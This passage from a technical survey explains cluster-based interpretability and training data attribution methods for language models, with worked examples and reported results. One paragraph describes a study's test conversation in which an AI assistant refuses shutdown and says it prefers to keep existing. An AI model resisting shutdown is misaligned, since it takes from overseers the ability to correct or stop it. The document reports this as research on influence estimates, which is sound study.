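The studies of language models test stability only partly. Sharma and colleagues edited code without changing its meaning and compared the clusters before and after. The average Jaccard index was 0.71. It was about 0.67 after they renamed variables and could fall to 0.53 after they changed the code's structure, for example by reordering statements. At 0.53, only about half of the tokens that appear in either version of a cluster appear in both. Sharma and colleagues call the clusters robust, but the results for renaming support this better than the results for reordering do.

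*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* gives results for three random seeds. The effect of removing a concept hardly varied between them (0.493 ± 0.002 for RoBERTa on film reviews). The clusters may still have had different members each time, because different groupings can have equally strong effects. Specht and colleagues used one seed and the same settings for all layers and models. This makes their comparisons more consistent but doesn't show how much the clusters would change with another seed.

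The number of clusters is mostly a matter of judgement. Dalvi and colleagues tried the elbow method and the silhouette score, which compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest one, and found neither reliable. They chose 1,000 to avoid very large and very small clusters. Sharma and colleagues also found no clear elbow and chose 350. More than one number can produce meaningful clusters. Annotators examined 187 of the BERT clusters together with their closest neighbours in the tree, and in 142 cases the merged cluster was also meaningful. For example, American rock bands and British rock bands merge into rock bands. A cluster that disappears when the number of clusters changes may therefore have merged into a broader concept, which an analyst can check by tracing where its members went.

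### Whether the model uses it

A stable cluster may still have no effect on the output. If the next layer gave the topic activation a weight of 0, the four sentences would still split by topic, but the output would depend only on sentiment. To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers remove it and observe the output. A common method deletes the direction v of the cluster's centre from a representation x:

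x′ = x − (x · v / ‖v‖²) v

This can remove more than the named concept. The centre of the soup cluster is (0, 0.5), which points along the sentiment axis. Removing this direction from "The soup was lovely", at (0, 1), gives (0, 0), which deletes the sentiment. The output would change, and an analyst might conclude that the network uses the topic of soup, although it uses only sentiment. This happens because the formula measures directions from zero. If the analyst first subtracts the average of all four sentences, (1.5, 0.5), the centre becomes (−1.5, 0), which lies along the topic axis.

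Analysts should also compare the effect with the effects of removing a random direction and the centres of other clusters. If any of these removals changes the output as much, the test provides little evidence about the concept.

Published tests show that clusters can carry information that affects predictions. When Yu and colleagues altered representations to remove LACOAT's most important cluster, the prediction changed in up to 46% of cases. Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important concepts from images, and the network then misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. However, deleting parts of an image could cause errors by itself. Ghorbani and colleagues also placed examples of the four most important concepts at random on a blank background, and the network recognised 20 of the 100 classes more than 80% of the time. This is stronger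 evidence that the network can recognise a class from these segments alone, even without the normal arrangement of an object's parts.

A large effect can also be hard to interpret. In tests by Garg and colleagues, a codebook that links two layers of RoBERTa had the strongest effect on film reviews, where removing its concepts reduced the probe's accuracy from about 88% to 6%. With only two possible answers, a probe with no information would be right about half the time. At 6% it is almost always wrong, so the altered representation still contains information about the answer. Each review lost the direction of its own concept, and the probe may classify a positive review as negative once the direction that marks it as positive is gone. The experiment shows that the direction matters to the probe, but removing it may affect the network itself differently.

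Matching outputs are weaker evidence than removal. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, built a surrogate from clusters at four layers of an image classifier, with 15 clusters per layer. For each layer, it estimates

probability of a class = Σ (probability of a cluster) × (share of that class in the cluster)

Suppose an image belongs to one cluster with a probability of 0.8 and to another with a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that 90% of the training images in the first cluster show horses, and 10% of those in the second do. The layer's estimate for "horse" is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The surrogate averages the estimates of all four layers.

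The surrogate agreed with the original network on 92.3% of test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It agreed on only 61% for the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 result shows that a few clusters can preserve most of the information needed to predict the network's answers on an easy task. As with any surrogate, this agreement doesn't show that the network computes its answers from those clusters.

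### Whether the name is right

A good name lets someone who hasn't seen the cluster predict which new items will belong to it. For example, suppose an analyst gives the name "decimal numbers" to the BERT cluster of decimal numbers used as percentages, and a second person uses this name to pick members from a fresh sample. The second person picks all 50 tokens that belong to the cluster, but also 50 sums of money that belong to the neighbouring one, so only half of the picks are correct. "Percentages" would be a better name because it excludes the sums of money. An analyst who looks only at the cluster can't tell which name is better, because both fit all its members.

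A name can also fit a neuron on one dataset but not on another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons and directions in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. Those from novels described people taking objects out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. An analyst with only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear but misleading name.

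The researchers then had annotators search for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the random sets. The neurons were therefore no more meaningful than directions chosen by chance. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

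Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of the layer. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction within a dataset tend to be neighbours, so they usually have something in common. A cluster is also a group of neighbours, so its name may describe only the part of it that one dataset fills, though the experiment didn't test clusters. Dalvi and colleagues clustered words from news, so their names would need testing on recipes or legal texts before being used to explain BERT's behaviour there.

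More varied text reduces the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studied may avoid the illusion because their example texts came from at least two parts of the Pile, a large and diverse collection. It also studied only neurons linked to predicting a particular next token, and these are likely to behave more consistently. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron is strongly active in only one kind of text.

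Naming hundreds of clusters by hand takes a long time, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write labels and descriptions for clusters of code. Given only the tokens, it labelled "<" an opening bracket where the sign actually restricted a data type, so they added lines of code and worked examples to the instructions. An expert then rated 95.8% of the labels acceptable. The expert preferred GPT-4o's descriptions of meaning to the human ones in 83.2% of cases, and its syntactic labels in 38.4%. These ratings show that the labels suit the examples, but they don't test whether someone could use the labels to predict new members.

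Language models used as judges raise a similar problem, because they can prefer clusters that have less influence on the prediction. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* used Claude Haiku, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek to rank clusters from k-means, hierarchical clustering and a codebook by how well they fitted a model's prediction. For Llama-2-7B on news topics, the judges ranked k-means first by a wide margin. Yet removing a k-means concept changed Llama's confidence by only 0.010, compared with 0.028 for the codebook and 0.026 for hierarchical clustering. The judges also agreed with one another much less here than in the other settings.

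Automatic labels can score well even when the network has learned nothing. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites evidence that labels for sparse autoencoder features can score similarly for trained networks and for networks with random parameters. The paper's program sorts the features of an attribution graph into named groups, using fixed rules and a few prompts written to test each concept. Because of the evidence about scores, Birardi and Paulo test the names by intervening in the model. If a group named "Texas" represents Texas, suppressing it and strengthening the group for another state should make the model answer with that other state's capital.

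They tried this in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, for all 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 states. The intended capital appeared in 72.8% of cases, compared with 0.7% when they changed equally many random features in the same layers and 4.2% when they changed the most influential features regardless of name. For each pair, they searched for the combination of groups and the strength that worked best, so 72.8% is higher than a single fixed intervention would achieve. They also tuned the strength for the random features, so the gap between 72.8% and 0.7% is good evidence that the names contain real information.

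Swaps worked for 77.8% of pairs of fictional characters and their authors, 41.7% of products and company founders, and 18.9% of paintings and painters. The random features reached at most 7.6%. A failed swap doesn't prove that a name is wrong, because the model may not have learned the answer well enough to produce it. For example, some state capitals were hard to produce because the model gave them a low probability even before the intervention.

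## Estimating what a prediction owes to each training example

A cluster can show that a network treats certain inputs alike, but not which training examples caused this. Training data attribution methods try to identify those examples. They are based on the leave-one-out effect, the change in a model's output when the model is retrained without one training example. Measuring this effect for every example requires a separate training run for each one, so practical methods estimate it.

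### A line through three points

When a line through the origin, y = w × x, is fitted to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), the w with the smallest squared error is the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x², which is 23/14, or 1.643. This is also the line's prediction at x = 1. Refitting without the third point lowers w to 1.000, so that point's leave-one-out effect on this prediction is −0.643. Refitting without the first point raises w to 1.692, an effect of +0.049.

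An influence function is a formula that estimates how much a training example affects a prediction, without refitting the model. The statistician Frank Hampel published the idea in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

The derivation starts with slopes. If each point's loss is half its squared error, the slope of that loss is

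g = −x × (y − w × x)

At w = 1.643, the slopes are 0.643, 2.571 and −3.214. Training moves w against the slope, so the third point pulls w up and the other two pull it down. These pulls balance at the best w, so the slopes add up to zero.

Now let the third point's loss count 1 + ε times. With ε = 0 nothing changes, and with ε = −1 the point is gone. The change adds a slope of ε × g, and w has to move until the slopes balance again. How far it moves depends on the curvature of the loss, which is how much the slope changes when w grows by 1. Each point contributes x² to the curvature, so the total is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The slopes balance when

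14 × change in w + ε × g ≈ 0

For ε = −1, w changes by g/14. The change is −0.230 for the third point, so the formula predicts w = 1.413. For the first point, the change is +0.046 and the predicted w is 1.689.

In a network, g becomes a vector, and the curvature becomes a square table called the Hessian, H. Each entry of H is the rate at which the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter grows. Instead of dividing by 14, the analyst multiplies by the inverse of the table:

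change in parameters ≈ H⁻¹ g

change in output ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹ g

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output. Both gradients and the curvature come from the trained model, so nobody has to retrain it.

Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the training example would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Other papers give positive scores to harmful examples, so a reader has to check the convention before interpreting a score.

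### Points with high leverage

| Point removed | w after refitting | w by the formula | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.692 | 1.689 | 0.07 |
| (2, 2) | 1.900 | 1.827 | 0.29 |
| (3, 6) | 1.000 | 1.413 | 0.64 |

The formula is almost exact for the first point but gives only about a third of the third point's effect, because it keeps the curvature at 14. Removing the third point also removes the 9 it contributed to the curvature, leaving 5. With a curvature of 5, the same pull of 3.214 moves w by 0.643, which is the true effect.

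A point's leverage is its share of the curvature, here x²/14. For linear regression,

true change = estimated change / (1 − leverage)

For the third point, this is 0.230/0.357, or 0.643. Neural networks have no such exact correction because their curvature also changes as the parameters move.

*Measuring Stochastic Data Complexity with Boltzmann Influence Functions* (2024) describes the same approximation in general terms. The best parameters are a function of ε, called the response function, and the formula approximates this function with its tangent line at ε = 0. The approximation is accurate if removing the example changes the parameters little. An example has almost no leverage if a million similar ones determine the same parameters, but high leverage if few others constrain them, for instance if it is the only text that mentions some fact. The formula can therefore be least accurate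 for high-leverage examples, which are the ones an investigator most wants to find.

### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that networks violate both assumptions because they have many equally good solutions and training usually stops before reaching any of them. The slopes then don't balance, and the curvature in some directions can be negative, or zero, which makes the formula divide by zero.

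Practitioners therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, a version of the curvature that is never negative for the usual losses. They also add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction:

change in output ≈ ∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ g

I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These repairs might look like mere approximations to the leave-one-out effect. Bae and colleagues showed in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that the repaired formula answers a different question. They called the quantity it estimates the proximal Bregman response function. It starts from the trained parameters θₛ and finds the parameters θ that minimise

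difference in predictions on the training data + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖² + ε × loss on the chosen example

A negative ε pushes the model to do worse on the chosen example, while the first two terms keep its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. The formula gives the exact slope of this response at ε = 0 and a straight-line approximation for larger changes.

For the line through three points, with λ = 0, the new question has the same answer as refitting, 1.000. For a network the two answers can differ widely, because retraining from a new random start may lead to very different parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) cites several papers that had found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks. Bae and colleagues' result suggests that part of this apparent inaccuracy came from comparing the formula with the wrong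 quantity. The formula is still an imperfect substitute for retraining when someone wants to know what would have happened without an example.

### Cheaper gradients and curvature

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert. The simplest alternative is to ignore curvature and score each example by ∇f · g, the similarity of the two gradients.

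Gradient similarity can be misleading because it ignores curvature. Suppose two training examples have the gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the output's gradient is (1, 1). Gradient similarity gives both examples a score of 1. If the curvature is 100 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the influence function gives them scores of 0.01 and 1. Many other examples constrain the first parameter, so removing one hardly changes it. Adding damping with λ = 10 changes the scores to 0.009 and 0.09, so the second example is ten times as influential as the first instead of a hundred times. The analyst chooses λ, much as a user of LIME chooses the kernel width.

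K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the table smaller. A layer's gradient combines the activations that enter the layer with the slopes of the loss at its outputs. K-FAC keeps one table for the activations and another for the slopes, and assumes the two vary independently. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full table would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries, whereas these two have about 34 million in total. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's main directions but measures the curvature along each one from the data.

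TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) shrinks the gradients instead. As Barez and colleagues describe, it approximates the trained model with a linear one and multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which produces a much shorter vector while roughly preserving the similarities between gradients. TRAK then estimates influence from these vectors and averages the results over a few separately trained models.

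Even with short vectors, the whole training set has to pass through the model. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution, on a model with 110 billion parameters, using four H200 processors. With shortened gradients, it processed 6.9 sequences of 512 tokens a second for gradient similarity and 5.6 for EK-FAC. At the EK-FAC speed, a trillion tokens of training text would take about 11 years.

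Another approach trains the model on an output and measures the effect on each training example. The influence formula gives the same number if the two gradients swap places, so this effect should resemble the one that training on the example has on the output. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train one copy of the model to make a generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, with ten steps each. This method needs only the losses of individual training examples, not their gradients. Each example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies, so it doesn't show whether the example made the text more or less likely.

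### Following the training run

Some methods trace an example's effect through the actual training run, so they don't have to assume that training has finished. In the earlier taxi-fare model, w begins at 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the short and long trips contribute slopes of −1 and −4. If the engineer leaves the long trip out of the first step only, w goes to 1.1 instead of 1.5, a shift of −0.4. The curvature is 5, so each later step multiplies the shift by 1 − 0.1 × 5, or 0.5. The shift is −0.2 after the second step and −0.1 after the third, because later training gradually makes up for the omission.

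In general, if η is the learning rate, the shift at the end of training is approximately

(I − ηH) × … × (I − ηH) × η g

The estimate has one factor for each later step, and each factor includes the curvature at that step. It approximates the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which researchers measure by replaying the same run, with the same random choices and order of examples, but leaving one example out of one step.

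TracIn, an early method, adds up gradient similarities at several saved checkpoints without the shrinking factors. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and approximates how the effect passes through each. MAGIC works backwards through every step and calculates the derivative exactly. MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through the whole run for each prediction, so *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) proposes estimating the scores for many predictions together from a limited number of these passes.

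### Errors along the way

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured where these estimates go wrong. One large error comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Most formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train networks with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second.

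In the taxi model, the division in AdamW's first step cancels the size of the slope, so w moves by the learning rate whether the slope is −5 or −1. Leaving out the long trip therefore doesn't change that step, although the formula for plain gradient descent predicts a shift of −0.4. The omission affects only later steps, through the running averages.

Deng and colleagues therefore derived AdamW-influence, which also follows the change through these averages. For GPT-2, trained further on Wikipedia text at a learning rate of 0.00001, the rank correlation between the scores and actual replays rose from 0.480 to 0.842. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, it rose from 0.526 to 0.791 at the same learning rate, but only from 0.015 to 0.090 at a rate of 0.001.

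Most of the remaining error comes from treating each step's effect as linear. A larger learning rate increases this error at every step, and the error accumulates over more steps in a longer run. Rounding and other hardware effects contributed little. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which examples have the largest errors. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors.

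The trade-off also affects how engineers use the scores to select training data. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but adds more error. On the digits, the best lookahead was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

Liu and colleagues compared the main estimators on the same replayed training runs. They trained each model for 16 steps on 512 short sequences, then replayed the run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time. They recorded the change in loss on 64 other texts. The times below are for scoring all 64 texts on one B200 processor.

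| Method | GPT-2: correlation | GPT-2: seconds | Qwen2.5-1.5B: correlation | Qwen2.5-1.5B: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.845 | 1,137 | out of memory | – |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradient entries | 0.762 | 28 | 0.639 | 103 |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | 1,265 | out of memory | – |
| SOURCE | 0.773 | 846 | 0.275 | 28,026 |
| EK-FAC | 0.664 | 17 | 0.434 | 447 |
| TrackStar | 0.523 | 34 | 0.332 | 289 |

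TrackStar, like TRAK, works with shortened gradients. On GPT-2, EK-FAC achieves most of MAGIC's accuracy in about a seventieth of the time. All the methods that could run on the larger model did worse on it than on GPT-2. The comparison favours methods that follow the training run, because it uses very short runs with a small learning rate and its replays measure exactly what those methods estimate. Some of the researchers had also developed AdamW-influence.

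### Surrogates whose inputs are training sets

Datamodels estimate influence by retraining, but they spread the cost over all examples. An analyst trains many models on random subsets of the training data and records each model's output for one test input. A linear regression then predicts the output from which examples were in the subset:

output ≈ b + Σ βᵢ × (1 if example i is in the subset, otherwise 0)

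A datamodel is a surrogate model of the whole training procedure. LIME deletes words from a text and measures how the output changes, and a datamodel does the same with examples in a training set. The coefficient for each example is its attribution score.

The three points have seven non-empty subsets, so an analyst can fit the line to each of them. The best datamodel for w is

w ≈ 1.18 − 0.08 × first − 0.19 × second + 0.76 × third

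The datamodel's R² over the seven subsets is 0.98. It predicts that removing the third point lowers w by 0.76, while the influence function predicts 0.23 and the true effect is 0.64. The datamodel is closer because it is fitted to subsets that include ones without the point. It is not exact because each coefficient averages a point's effect over subsets of different sizes. Data Shapley also averages over subsets, applying the Shapley rule to training examples instead of features.

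Datamodels require many training runs, so Barez and colleagues present TRAK as an alternative. They report that it matches the quality of datamodels with much less computation.

### Scoring the scores

Researchers usually test attribution scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which also involves training models on random subsets. In *FrED*'s (2026) definition, they predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the examples in its subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs.

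For the line, the influence function's scores for including each point are −0.046, −0.184 and +0.230. The table compares the sums of these scores with the actual fits for every pair of points.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Actual w |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | −0.230 | 1.000 |
| Second and third | 0.046 | 1.692 |
| First and third | 0.184 | 1.900 |

The order is the same, so the LDS is 1, even though the formula misses almost two thirds of the third point's effect. A high LDS is therefore evidence of which data matter more, but not of how much the output would change.

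*RL-IF* (2026), which applies attribution to agents that learn by trial and error, explains that researchers remove whole subsets because removing one record often changes the result less than random variation between training runs does. It adds that the LDS assumes the effects of examples roughly add up. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets that each keep half of GPT-2's training blocks, while other tests remove only 1% of the data. A score on one of these tests is a poor guide to performance on the other, just as a surrogate's fidelity holds only for the inputs used to measure it.

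*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used the LDS to test MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Half of the training text came from the web, and the other half was four kinds of artificial data: worked examples, single sums, descriptions in words, and computer code. The models had to solve 200 problems that combined two operations in an order absent from training.

MAGIC failed on a model with 86 million parameters over a full run of 30,518 steps. Its derivative grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step it traced back. At 0.4%, the derivative grows by a factor of more than 10⁵² over the run, while the usual 32-bit format can hold numbers only up to about 3 × 10³⁸. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite. When Lee and colleagues limited the derivative's size, all the scores were finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With 12 subsets per run,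 neither value was distinguishable from chance.

MAGIC worked very well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues started from four saved checkpoints of a larger model and traced only the next 100 steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 for every stretch and at least 0.99 for three of them. Gradient similarity at a single checkpoint scored close to zero on the same tests. The smaller model's LDS dropped to −0.08 when the stretch grew to 400 steps, though the batches also became smaller. This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' finding that errors accumulate with each step.

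### One training run or many

Scores that are accurate for one training run may not apply to another. Lee and colleagues' scores almost perfectly predicted the effect of removing data in one run. But when they scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the rank correlations between runs ranged from −0.01 to 0.09, so one run's scores were nearly useless for predicting which blocks would matter in another.

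The question "What would happen without this example?" can therefore refer either to a replay of one particular training run, which MAGIC estimates, or to the average over many possible runs. Someone investigating a released model may care about the run that produced it, but deciding which data to buy for the next model requires the average, because the next run will have different random choices.

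Measuring the average directly can take many training runs. Suppose a model's output varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, and removing an example shifts the average by 0.001. To make the shift twice as large as its standard error, a researcher would need about 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. If removing a group shifts the average by 0.05, one run with the group and one without it are usually enough. Averaging over several trained models, as TRAK does, reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it.

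Some broader patterns did appear in all of Lee and colleagues' runs. Worked examples and single sums were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. In the larger model, their share of these blocks was 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the training data. Claims about kinds of data may therefore be more reliable than claims about single texts.

### Groups that matter when their members don't

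If the point (3, 6) occurs twice in the training data for the line, the best w is 1.783. Removing either copy lowers w by only 0.140, because the other copy still raises it. Removing both lowers w by 0.783, almost three times the sum of the two single effects. A search that measures each example's effect separately could overlook both copies.

Web text contains many near-copies, so redundancy is a practical problem for attribution methods. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) changes one property of an artificial text collection at a time and finds that redundancy lowers these methods' performance. It links the problem to averaging scores over all of a document's tokens, and gets better results by adding up only the highest token scores.

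Lee and colleagues started from a checkpoint at which the larger model solved 17 of the 200 problems and continued training with one whole family of data removed at a time. As a control, they removed the same number of blocks at random, and the model then solved 148 problems.

| Removed | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |
| Computer code | 139 |
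| Single sums | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

When trained without worked examples, the model failed every problem. Yet the scores of individual worked examples averaged close to zero because the helpful and harmful ones cancelled out, so adding them up would have suggested that worked examples hardly mattered as a group. Part of the discrepancy may come from longer training, since the deletion runs passed through the data eight times, whereas the scores covered only 100 steps. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have needed them to learn the answer format as well as the calculations.

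### How far the methods agree

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 attribution methods on seven models and five tasks. Some methods use gradients, some use the model's internal representations, some use a separate model that turns texts into vectors, and some count shared words.

The rank correlation between gradient-based and text-vector methods was negligible. Methods that used the same source of information produced more similar rankings, but only the text-vector methods did so consistently. These patterns were much the same across models.

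The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only when both methods used the same source of information. When the sources differed, it exceeded 0.65 only if one method used shared words and the other used text vectors.

The rankings from gradient similarity and influence functions had almost no correlation on average, but each method could be used to predict the other's choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. Another explanation is possible, because their test fits a separate predictor for each test document, and this predictor may learn that a higher score under one method means a lower rank under the other. Two methods with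 exactly opposite rankings would therefore pass the test perfectly. If rankings agree for some test documents and are reversed for others, the average correlation can be zero while the accuracy stays high. Anyone who wants to replace a method with one that needs less compute should check the sign of the correlation as well as the accuracy.

Different benchmarks favor different methods. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Berdoz and colleagues compared methods by retraining a small model on literary texts without the 20, 50 or 100 examples that each method ranked highest. Removing the examples chosen by their own method raised the loss on the generated texts more than removing those chosen by BM25, TrackStar or a text-vector method. But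 the test covered only four generated texts, and retraining was practical mainly because the model was trained on just 2 million tokens.

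## What influence estimates find in language models

Retraining a large language model to check influence scores is very expensive, so researchers have often just read the highest-scoring training texts and judged whether the scores made sense. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), by a team from Anthropic and the University of Toronto, first made it possible to find such texts for large language models. The team applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters, while earlier work had reached only 300 million.

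In one test conversation, an AI assistant refuses to be shut down and writes that it would prefer to continue existing. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training texts shared short strings of words with this answer, such as "continue" or "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in America after the Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential text was a scene from a novel in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. The next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

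The team concluded that larger models generalise more abstractly, and that a model playing such a role imitates similar scenes in its training data rather than planning. But part of the theme comes from the reader, and people find themes easily. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found them even for random directions in BERT. The comparison with the smaller model offers some protection against this error, because the texts ranked most influential for that model showed no such theme.

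Another result fits less well with abstract generalisation. A training text had a noticeable influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" would have almost no influence on a model's completion of "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

The team searched only part of the pretraining data, the text on which a model first learns to predict the next token. The scores also didn't cover the assistant's fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples.

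### Answers and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models look up the solutions to simple maths problems or apply a general method. They used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved working out sums such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope between two points, or solving linear equations.

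To compare answers of different lengths, the researchers divided each score by the answer's information content, which is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has an information content of about 4.6, so a document that raises the answer's log-probability by 0.46 scores 0.1. Documents usually had lower scores for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which suggests that the models depend less on any single document when they reason.

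Among the 500 most influential documents for each question, the researchers found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. For the reasoning questions, they found an answer twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, even though they also counted answers whose steps appeared in separate documents. The influential documents for these questions instead included explanations of the method. Documents that show how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions for the smaller model and for all 20 for the larger one.

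A document's influence on one reasoning question also tended to predict its influence on other questions of the same type with different numbers. This did not hold for most pairs of factual questions, or for most control questions that looked like maths problems but required no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents and apply them to new numbers.

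The missing answers are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because there were few complete answers to find. When the researchers searched part of the collection by keyword, they found individual steps in documents outside the top 500 for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a complete answer for only one. The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the pretraining data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models could depend on rare documents outside it, though they think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. The correlations between questions are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on whether the sample includes a particular answer.

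Code was overrepresented among the documents that most helped with reasoning, but also among those that most hindered it. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern for worked examples in their arithmetic models. A large positive or negative score may therefore show mainly that a text is relevant to a task.

### Texts that state a fact

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages. They used TrackStar to score every passage, rather than a sample, for 5,415 facts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA".

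To judge each method's top ten passages, they used a separate language model to check whether any of the ten stated the fact. They also trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the correct answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
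| Gecko (text vectors) | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Keyword search is better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar is better at finding passages that make the model more likely to produce that fact. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state a fact raised the model's probability of producing it by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences retrieved by TrackStar.

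The model may still have learned its facts from texts that state them, because the extra step takes place after training has finished. By then the model may already have learned that Munich is in Germany, so another sentence stating this would change little, even if the model learned the fact from similar sentences. The test also favours TrackStar, which uses gradients from the same finished model.

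The retrieved passages suggest that a text can support a fact in several ways without stating it. For the prediction that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor in California called Alemayehu Mariam, so the model may have relied on the first name. For a person whose native language was Dutch, the top passage gave Amsterdam as the birthplace. Other results look like noise, such as the top passage for "Cadillac was formed in the city of: Detroit", which advertised a podcast about games and comics.

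The lists can also reveal faults in a test. Of the 1,592 answers marked wrong, 28.5% had a retrieved passage that supported them. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian".

Results from small collections can be misleading. Chang and colleagues scored TRAK by finding the highest-ranked sentence that stated each fact and averaging one divided by its rank. TRAK scored 0.401 when the collection had only 300 unrelated sentences per fact, but 0.001 when it had 19.6 million sentences in total. Part of the difficulty is that long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients. On C4, a simplified version of TrackStar put a supporting passage in the top ten for 1.5% of facts, but for 39.3% when it compared only the gradients' directions.

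### Removing the evidence and retraining

None of these studies established which texts had taught the model a fact or skill. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this in *Under the Influence* by training a second model without the relevant texts. If the second model lacked the ability, the first had probably learned it from those texts, and the researchers could check whether influence scores found them.

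The researchers trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of freely usable text. They used a parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, to remove one of four grammatical patterns from this text. Each test question was a pair of sentences that differed only in whether the pattern was correct, and the model passed if it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. Random guessing would score 50%.

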